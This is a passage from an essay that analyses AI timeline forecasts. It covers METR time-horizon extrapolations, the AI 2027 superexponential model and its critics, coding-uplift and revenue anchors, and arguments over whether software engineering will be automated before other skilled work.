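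months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

A work month is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, which takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine months at the current pace. The following table counts from November 2026 and also shows the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

| Threshold (50% success) | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
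| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months: September 2027 | 18 months: mid-2028 |
| A work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months: October 2028 | 43 months: mid-2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months: autumn 2029 | 67 months: mid-2032 |

These dates span almost five years, although they all start from the same measurement. Setting the threshold twice as high adds only one doubling time to the wait, but the whole wait doubles if ability takes twice as long to double. An error in the doubling time therefore shifts the date more when the threshold is further away.

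Forecasters who want the AI to succeed 80% of the time have to start from a much shorter horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. At the same ratio, today's 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about five hours, and reaching any threshold would take another 2.5 doublings. That adds nine months at the faster pace and 17 at the slower one. The real delay could be quite different, since *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in METR's 80% horizons at an order of magnitude, or 3.3 doublings.

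Mistakes in timing the human workers could affect METR's time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating each task's human time as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

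If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every AI's horizon would double, but horizons would still grow at the same pace. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves a forecast by only about four months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's chart shows.

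### Which horizon would be enough?

Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project lists this uncertainty among the "huge weaknesses" of its method and adds that possibly no finite horizon would be enough.

METR's tasks are difficult to forecast from because they differ from an engineer's job in ways that task length doesn't measure. Engineers at an AI company work with colleagues in a large codebase that they know well, often without a test for whether they have finished. If AI stays weak at that kind of work, even a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks might not be enough for a company to replace its engineers. If the skills carry over, a one-month horizon might be enough, since the shorter of the difficult coding projects take about a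 month.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives two very different estimates of the 80% horizon needed for a superhuman coder, the slightly more demanding milestone used in *AI 2027*. Jurkovic's central estimate was six work weeks. Lifland's was ten work years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The ends of Lifland's interval are almost 14 doublings apart, which would take more than four years even at the current pace.

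Estimates of the threshold also change with forecasters' impressions of individual models. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had cut the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, which brought the date forward by about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than those on benchmarks. Naam compared data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At 80% success, the inferred horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours,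 while Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes.

A constant factor of 33 would delay the forecast by only five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If so, the delay gets longer every month, and extrapolating METR's trend doesn't predict when the internal horizon will reach a given length.

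Naam's critics replied that the index may be a poor way to infer horizons, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The last objection matters a lot for horizons measured at 80% success, because if a quarter of the tasks in some range were impossible, no AI could reach 80% there.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes a similar point about METR's own chart. Skilled people often fail at long tasks too, so an AI could match them at every length and still fall below 50% on the longest ones. The piece therefore compares the AI's success rate with the human rate instead of a fixed percentage, and concludes that METR's horizons probably understate progress toward human level. On this measure, the trend reached human level in early 2026, or would reach it in late 2026 if the AI were compared with a stronger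 group of people. That estimate depends heavily on who METR recruited, and it still covers only METR's tidy tasks.

### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

The extrapolation from 27 hours assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic thought superexponential growth was about as likely as not. One reason to expect it is that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two, because anyone who can plan and correct mistakes over a month has most of the skills needed for two. They weren't sure this would hold for AI, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Another reason to expect a speed-up at some point is that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon,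 which steady doubling never reaches.

The forecast for *AI 2027* began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to a slowdown. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The forecast then added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. Finally, it shortened the remaining time to allow for AI's help with research.

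The superexponential case has a striking property. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on, and the total for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So in this case the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever it was at the start. The threshold also stops mattering much. Leaving out the later adjustments, the two growth assumptions give these waits from March 2025:

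| Threshold (80% success) | Exponential | Superexponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six work weeks (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten work years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The choice between the two thresholds is worth 28 months if growth is exponential and only eight if it is superexponential.

In 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique in which this curve was one of the main targets. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and titotal saw little reason to choose this one. An alternative with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted the past data about as well, but reached a horizon of only a few months by the time the forecast's curve had become infinite. titotal also objected that the forecast included no uncertainty in the starting horizon and treated a recent burst of progress as the long-run rate, and said that the written description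 did not match the code in some places.

Lifland read the critique before publication, accepted some of its points and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed about the method. He had already revised the model in May 2025, after another reader, Peter Johnson, suggested changes. The new version gave superexponential growth a lower starting probability, which rose as horizons grew. Lifland's median from this method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, although most of the delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research.

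Lifland also put more weight on another method, which tries to break the threshold problem into parts. The forecaster predicts when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for each remaining difference from the real job. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland added three months for large codebases, six for working from vague instructions without tests, and about seven for cost and speed. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch added 11, 18 and 13.5 months for the same differences. These numbers are still mostly intuition, but critics can dispute each one separately, which is harder with a single estimate such as "ten years".

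In August 2025, METR's plain exponential was doing better than the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes that month, and a reader of tdo's post pointed out that the *AI 2027* curve showed four hours by the end of the year. Progress then sped up, and *METR Time Horizons* put growth in early 2026 at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

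Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests that part of this acceleration could be an illusion. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long it takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. AIs crossed this easy stretch around 2024, just when growth seemed to speed up. But the fast pace continued for longer tasks. On METR's updated suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 3.7 months on average.

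Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026. The two estimates use different tasks, but together they suggest a switch to a higher constant rate more than continuous acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' computing, but there was no sign of that by November. Epoch AI also found acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that other skills may not have sped up.

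The horizon data alone can't determine a date, because four reasonable curves in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. The choice of curve matters a great deal in the AI Futures Model, which projects horizons against effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rather than calendar time. When a reader set the December 2025 version to plain exponential growth, its forecast for automated coding was 2042, while Kokotajlo's median at the time was late 2029.

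### Coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating the date of AC that don't use time horizons. The group prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. As that quantity repeatedly doubles, uplift rises from 2 to 3, then 5, 9 and 17.

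The simple version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months

That gives May 2028. A big advantage is that the choice of threshold affects the date much less. The project's full model puts AC at an uplift of 32 in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by only three and a half months.

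The weak point is the current value. The next table keeps Kokotajlo's threshold and doubling time and changes only the uplift in August 2026.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date of AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's early-2026 developer study | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

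The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. Staff estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this to three and a half months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. The authors suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them. This doesn't affect the doubling time if the staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same proportion, but if they have become more enthusiastic over time, part of the growth isn't real.

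### METR's trials of developer speed

Controlled trials don't rely on developers' impressions, but those run so far have found surprisingly low uplift. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work, reports that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%. If that means tasks took 19% longer, the uplift was about 0.84 and uplift minus 1 was negative. A negative quantity can't grow exponentially into a positive one, so in 2025 the project's method would have produced no date.

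By February 2026, METR had estimated the uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2 in a follow-up. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. This bias presumably grows as AI improves, since more developers will be unwilling to do any of their work without it. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

In November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids this problem, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants used AI, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

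This compares the newer model with the older one, not with working without AI, so it can't determine the extrapolation's starting point or growth rate. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.2, a further factor of 1.8 would raise it to about 2.2, and uplift minus 1 would have grown almost sixfold. If Opus 4.6 already gave 2, the new figure would be 3.6, and uplift minus 1 would have grown only 2.6 times. The pilot also covered only one task, which may have suited one of the models particularly well.

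Forecasters sometimes combine coding uplift with the speed-up of AI research as a whole, but the two can differ greatly. An engineer who codes four times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish. Lifland and colleagues based their November 2026 update on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

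### Revenue

The project's other new anchor is revenue. Customers pay for AI that does useful work, including the messy work that benchmarks leave out, so revenue roughly tracks how useful AI has become. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had passed $10 billion.

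If an AI company's revenue grows tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, the same pace as METR's time horizon. To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to estimate how much revenue the company would have when it no longer needed human engineers. Revenue of $10 billion would grow to $100 billion in one year and $1 trillion in two, so a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by only a year if the growth continues.

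That growth rate can't last long, because two more years of it would take the company's revenue from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, which have little to do with whether AI can replace an engineer. And a company that used its best model only for its own research would earn nothing from it directly, so an AC could exist without showing up in revenue.

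The project's forecasters were surprised that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for AC, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were more independent. The same three people chose the inputs for all of them, knowing roughly what dates they expected, and each method assumes that the unusually fast growth of the past two years will continue until AI can do the job.

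## Why expect software engineering to be automated before most other skilled work?

Anyone who forecasts broad competence by extrapolating coding ability assumes that AI will master software engineering well before most other skilled work. This doesn't follow from the definitions, but there are four main reasons to expect it: programs can check code automatically, AI has plenty of code to learn from, AI companies want coding more than other skills, and mistakes in software are easy to undo.

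### Tests make good rewards

One argument for coding first starts from how companies train AI:

1. Reinforcement learning improves an AI fastest at tasks that a program can mark quickly, cheaply and accurately.
2. A program can mark much of software engineering by running the code against tests, but can't mark most other skilled work so easily.
3. AI companies will keep relying heavily on reinforcement learning.

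If all three are true, AI should reach skilled human level in software engineering earlier than in most other fields.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that tests help AI both learn software engineering (SWE) and do it. Companies can use test results as rewards in training. The trained AI can then write its own tests, run its program against them and fix whatever fails, repeating the process as it works. A failing test will often reveal where the AI misunderstood something or made a poor choice. AI seems to be far better at tasks it can check for itself than at tasks that only its trainers can check. Greenblatt sees a much smaller difference between tasks that only the trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

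In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated that public models could succeed half the time on software tasks that take people between a month and several years, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. That is about 20 times METR's time horizon, whereas Greenblatt had expected four times. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, the horizon was a half to a third of METR's. So even within software, the horizon varied by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the kind of task.

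Greenblatt also set AIs to work on two software projects that would each have taken people between 3 and 30 years of labour. With an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, the AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. One of the resulting programs came close to or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. The AIs did much worse on an AI research task, where they had to improve something that people had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, spending most of their time on small adjustments. They were bad at finding ideas and judging which were worth pursuing.

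An AI gets much less feedback when it is trained to choose research directions than when it is trained to write software. To find out whether an idea improves a large AI model, researchers may have to train one, and a disappointing result doesn't show whether the idea was bad or the team carried it out badly. If a set of software tests takes a minute and a research experiment takes a week, a single computer could check about 10,000 programs in the time it takes to test one research idea, and the experiment probably needs many computers. Small experiments take less computing power, but their results don't always hold for large models. Greenblatt therefore counts only some AI research tasks as easy to check, such as writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment or building a simple internal tool.

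Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks that AI research is easier to check than this suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Cindy Wu had objected that someone first has to define a measure that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, and that a real advance improves results on many of them at once. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was an advance in translation that also turned out to be good at generating images. This answers the worry about gaming better than the worry about cost, because measuring an improvement in a large model still takes a large training run.

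A broader objection is that other skills are improving fast too. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that people often assume AI is improving slowly at a skill because it is worse at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check, and cites gains in law, finance and philosophical argument. Such work can often still be checked with more effort. A lawyer can mark a legal brief, for example, though this takes longer and costs more than running a test program. The same training methods still work on these tasks, and some of what AI learns from easily checked tasks carries over to others.

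AI is also making other work easier to check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI finds in papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99% in a test with a single error per paper. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. If companies can use such checkers to score work in training, software will lose some of its advantage. But finding errors measures only part of a paper's quality, because a paper without errors can still address a question that wasn't worth studying.

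People who expect coding first can accept nearly all of this, because coding would still come first if other fields were only two years behind. Todd's objection mainly weakens the claim that other fields will take decades to catch up. He agrees that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Greenblatt suggests this is partly because, where companies do little reinforcement learning, an AI's judgement comes mainly from its initial training on text, which may be improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

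The argument from tests also applies to mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof completely. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, but also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. In mathematics, as in software, AI may therefore solve well-defined problems long before it can do everything the profession involves. If so, the argument from tests predicts which tasks AI will master early, but it predicts the order in which whole professions will be automated only to the extent that they consist of such tasks.

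### Code is plentiful and the work is digital

Language models first learn by predicting text in enormous collections of documents. These include a lot of working code, and many public projects also publish their change histories, bug reports and discussions of fixes. Engineers do nearly all their work on computers, so an AI can read the same files and run the same tools. If AI learns a job sooner when it has more examples and easier access to the work, software engineering should be among the first jobs it learns.

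Examples also make reinforcement learning more effective, because an AI that fails every attempt never gets a reward to learn from. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) therefore predicts that companies will first train an AI on records of professionals at work, so that it succeeds some of the time, and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

Other computer work may be harder to automate, partly because there is less training data for it. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel discussed an AI that could do a small business's taxes. It would have to search email and shopping accounts for receipts, chase missing invoices and ask the owner about doubtful expenses. Patel knew of no large collection of recordings of people using computers this way. The AI would also have to process images of the screen, and it might work for two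 hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job correctly.

Public code is mostly the finished product, which weakens the argument. It contains much less of the conversations in which a team worked out what the customer needed or rejected a design. Erdil and colleagues argue that internet text was enough for AI to master language but not to become a reliable agent, and compare the problem to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Public code is also scarce in some parts of the profession. *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, Second Thoughts' early look at AI in technology companies, gives the example of a start-up founder building apps for a niche platform with relatively little public code, a kind of work AI had not yet transformed.

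Companies can fill these gaps by paying professionals to record their work and by building realistic practice environments, but they can do the same for accounting. Translators, journalists and lawyers have also left huge written records. Software stands out because it has both a large written record and work that is easy to test.

### AI companies want it most

AI companies have unusually good reasons to train AI to do software engineering. An AI company's staff can use a coding AI every day and understand the work well enough to spot the AI's mistakes, and the company can sell it to others. If AI improves fastest where companies put the most effort, it should improve faster at coding than at most other skilled work.

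Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, began as Boris Cherny's side project in one of the company's experimental teams, and Anthropic's engineers quickly adopted it before its public release (Fortune, 2026). By February 2026 it was writing all of Cherny's code. A company building AI for hospital managers would have to find willing hospitals and learn how they work before it could test its product in the same way. Second Thoughts describes a dinner about knowledge work where someone observed that AI companies know their own employees' jobs best.

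AI companies may also have a strategic motive to automate software engineering that they lack for other work, such as accountancy. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a leading company that concentrates on AI for AI research because it is racing against China and other American companies. The more of its research it automates, the faster it can improve everything else.

Mechanize, a company founded by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, has the long-term aim of enabling the automation of all valuable work, but it currently focuses on software engineering. It sells AI companies simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks and are graded.

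AI companies have reasons to automate coding first, even though automating ordinary office work would give them a far larger market. Patel puts information technology at about 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. But AI was already good enough at coding to sell when it could do few other jobs reliably, and faster research from automated coding may be worth more to an AI company than the revenue it gives up.

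Companies can also train AI in several skills at once. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms building environments to teach AI to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. If AI lags at accounting mainly because companies have neglected it, the lag could shrink quickly once they invest in it. Companies' motives are therefore a reason to expect software engineering to get a head start, but they give little reason to expect the lead to last.

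### Mistakes are cheap to undo, and few laws stand in the way

Software teams usually keep every earlier version of their code, so if an AI breaks something, an engineer can often restore yesterday's version. A surgeon can't undo an operation this way. Software companies can also try a change on a few users before releasing it to everyone. Most programmers don't need a licence, whereas doctors and lawyers generally do. Employers can therefore give imperfect AI real work sooner in software than in medicine or law, and AI companies can learn from its mistakes.

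Some software mistakes are permanent, though. Restoring an earlier version won't make leaked passwords secret again. Software for aircraft or medical devices also has to satisfy regulators. But the contrast with medicine still seems right for most software.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, object that light regulation isn't enough for automation. They divide software development and many other kinds of knowledge work into three stages: deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI reduces the work in the second stage, but they think the first and third will resist automation in a way that better AI alone can't overcome, even in fields with few regulatory barriers.

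Engineers' experience gives this some support. Cherny still checked the code that Claude Code wrote, because someone has to make sure it is correct and safe. A study of coding agents found that human review offset the efficiency gains, so companies produced more code without finishing more software, according to an October Ars Technica report linked in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

But people review code largely because it might be wrong, and a more reliable AI should need less review. Someone would still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, but the same is true in accounting, architecture and law. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a better reason to expect slow automation everywhere than to expect another profession to be automated first.

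Low-stakes mistakes and light regulation mostly affect the adoption of AI. They affect its capability only indirectly, because when people use AI for real work, its developers see more failures they can learn from.

### Does finishing the job take broad competence?

All four arguments are stronger for writing code than for the rest of an engineer's job. If the rest requires most of the skills that other professions use, AI will automate coding tasks first but won't automate the whole profession until it is close to broad competence.

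In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, software engineer Steve Newman argues this by comparing two projects. In 2005 he and two friends built the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months, or about one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up without worrying much about the long term.

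Newman's next start-up, Scalyr, took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. Its product searched huge volumes of computer logs to help companies find faults in their software. Halfway through, the largest customer left and new ones were hard to find. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing data quickly and cheaply, and spent several years rebuilding the system around that. The engineers also had to look through a month of faults and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. Newman thinks the skills used to build Writely would have been completely inadequate for Scalyr, and often a hindrance.

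Newman also argues that large projects don't divide cleanly into separate tasks. An engineer who finishes one piece of code understands the problem a little better, and after twenty pieces may realize that the whole approach is wrong. If a company gives each piece to a different AI agent and discards the agent's memory afterwards, nobody builds up that understanding.

By this standard, AI will have automated software engineering when it can lead projects of at least 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours. Reaching that length from METR's latest horizon of 27 hours takes 12.9 more doublings. AI would get there around September 2030 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in spring 2034 if it doubles every seven months. Those dates are for a 50% success rate. Newman would allow a few more years for full competence, and puts little weight on such calculations.

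Greenblatt's experiments suggest that project size alone is less of an obstacle than Newman expected. AIs did months of useful work on very large projects without years of experience on them, but they prioritized badly and tended to stop too early. Greenblatt also found them especially good at replicating existing software, where someone else has already made most of the decisions Newman describes.

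A reader who works on language models commented on Newman's essay that AI research might be easier to automate than all of software engineering. In the reader's experience, a typical research project lasts three or four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. If that is right, AI could take over much of a laboratory's research while people still run its largest software systems, which would reverse the usual expectation that coding will be automated before research.

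Erdil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Newman's. They expect AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but it's hard to test whether it has understood a customer who doesn't know exactly what they want, or whether its code will be easy to maintain. Engineers would spend more time on planning, testing and coordination, much as they found other work when compilers took over writing machine code. Removing the need for engineers would take an AI that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. They conclude that software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs to be partly automated and one of the last to be fully automated.

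### Learning on the job

Patel's 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast focused on language models' inability to improve over months of work, even though they may start out better than an average person. New employees, by contrast, gradually learn what their employer likes, notice their own mistakes and find better ways to work. Patel had tried to get AI to edit transcripts, choose video clips and help write essays. By the fourth paragraph of an essay, the AI sometimes began to make good suggestions, but it lost that understanding when the session ended.

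Written notes preserve only part of what an AI model learns. Claude Code summarises a long session so that it can keep going, but it would often undo an improvement Patel had worked out with it because the reason for the change wasn't in the summary. An engineer who spends years on the same system relies on this kind of knowledge.

In a 2025 reply to the essay, Greenblatt argued that the difference between how people and AI learn on the job was one of degree. People learn largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could do something similar. AI was worse at judging its own results and needed more attempts to learn from them, but it was improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that something other than on-the-job learning usually held AI back in software, because AI still fell short of what people could do in three hours, which is too little time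 for people to learn much. AI can now handle much longer tasks, so its lack of on-the-job learning may matter more than it did then.

Patel's views have since changed. In November 2026 Patel still thought AI was worse than people at almost everything, and said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be a video editor. Even so, Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, because so much of their work can be checked. The claim that AI can't learn on the job had been a reason to expect slow progress everywhere, and became a reason to expect progress in a particular order. If the claim is right, AI should first master the work that needs such learning least, and well-defined coding and research problems may need it less than video editing does.

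### Does the Automated Coder milestone avoid the problem?

An AI can qualify as an Automated Coder (AC) without doing everything an engineer does, because the definition compares losing the engineers with losing the AI. Suppose a company makes 10 units of progress a month with both, 3 with its engineers alone and 4 with the AI alone. It would rather lose the engineers, so the AI qualifies. But losing them would still cut the company's progress by 60%, so they must be doing something valuable that the AI can't.

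Greenblatt uses a similar test from Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster. AI reaches "parity" in a field when firing all its human workers would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt distinguishes parity from full automation, where firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. The AI in the example above is an AC but is far from full automation.

This avoids Newman's objection only if a company can manage without the missing skills or get them from someone else. Under AC, the company loses its coders but keeps its researchers and managers, who could still decide what to build and talk to customers. They might find it much harder to replace an engineer's long experience with a particular system. The definition also doesn't specify how long the company must do without its engineers. The loss might matter little in the first month, but by the third year there might be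 nobody left who understands the product.

AC may therefore arrive well before the full automation of software engineering, and forecasters can reasonably expect it before broad competence. But AI would still have to learn the skills that AC leaves out, so an earlier date for AC means a longer gap between AC and broad competence, not an earlier date for both, except to the extent that automated coders speed up the remaining research.

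### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that people see and move without noticing how difficult it is because animals have been evolving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. It feels hard because people aren't very good at it, but it may take much less computation.

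Moravec's paradox implies that AI should master programming before plumbing, but not that it should master programming before mathematics, accounting or legal drafting, which are also abstract. If AI became as good as skilled professionals at all four in the same year while it still couldn't wire a house, that would fit the paradox but count against the idea that software will be automated first. The paradox also suggests that, within an engineer's job, AI should be able to design algorithms long before it can find its way around an unfamiliar program by looking at the screen, or notice in a meeting that a colleague is confused.

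The paradox is a weaker guide to how long automation will take. AI can now recognise images and hold a conversation, tasks that are easy for people but were once very hard for computers. Much of that progress came from large collections of examples, and progress in physical work may depend on something similar. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, the lag in physical work will look more like the result of a shortage of data than of a permanent difference in difficulty.

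### Broad automation before automated research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett reject the idea that AI will automate research first and everything else afterwards, for reasons to do with both economics and skills.

Erdil and Barnett's economic argument starts from the small contribution that research and development (R&D) makes to growth. They estimate that public and private R&D accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of annual US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. Most of the rest came from more machinery and buildings, better management and learning through practice. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on labour for R&D. They conclude that AI companies will usually earn more by automating ordinary work than by building AI for scientists.

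The part about skills uses the US government's list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, such as writing articles and applying for grants, but for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do all 14 could also do many routine jobs, so they expect AI to have taken over a large share of those jobs by then.

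This argument is convincing for medical research, but software engineering and AI research need much less physical work. AI companies can also use AI to speed up their own research before it can do a scientist's whole job. The small contribution of R&D to growth is evidence about where AI will create the most economic value, not about which skills it will learn first. A company might sell AI mainly to offices and still use its best coding AI on its own research.

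Erdil and Barnett's other reason applies more directly to AI research. They expect progress to depend on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' effort, so automated researchers could soon run short of chips. Erdil still doubts that AI could improve itself very far with a fixed supply of computing power, and this is now his main disagreement with Kokotajlo.

If they are right, then before AI transforms science, several waves of automation will have displaced workers across many industries, public opinion will have changed, and AI companies will be putting more effort into automating office work than into genius-level research. If instead AI automates coding first and other skilled work soon after, a few companies could have AI that beats top experts at nearly everything while most other workplaces look much as they did a year before.

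### One learner that improves everywhere

Coding might also have no lasting lead because AI companies train general models, and better learning methods tend to help in many fields. Patel notes that companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that these models then proved useful for much else. On this view, people notice AI's progress in software because it is easy to measure, while the same models are also improving at other work where progress is harder to measure.

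If AI could learn on the job, the order in which it mastered professions would depend less on automated tests and more on where employers used it. Patel's 2025 essay describes copies of the same AI working throughout the economy, each benefiting from what the others learn, so that a single system would in effect be learning every job at once. That system might learn sales from an office with thousands of copies faster than it learned programming from a small software team.

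If this view is right, new models should improve by similar amounts in many fields, including those where companies did little special training, and on-the-job learning should bring rapid gains in the jobs where AI is now weakest. If coding instead leads because it is easy to test, its lead should grow whenever companies do more reinforcement learning on code, and other fields should follow only as companies find ways to grade work in them.

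Today's training methods don't fit the single-learner view well. As Patel argued in December 2025, companies wouldn't need to teach models one piece of software after another if the models could learn at work as people do. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel expects on-the-job learning to arrive gradually, with weak versions first, so easily checked work may lose its advantage over several years rather than with a single new model.

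## Is AI measurably further ahead in software than in other work?

AI scores better in software than in most other kinds of work that researchers have tested. But researchers usually test AI's software skills with tasks that a program can check, and AI also does well at easily checked tasks in mathematics and science. High coding scores could therefore mean that AI is unusually good at software, or that it is good at checkable tasks, which are common in software. In the second case, AI might take as long to learn the parts of an engineer's job that no test covers as to learn a lawyer's or a manager's job.

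### Time horizons in other fields

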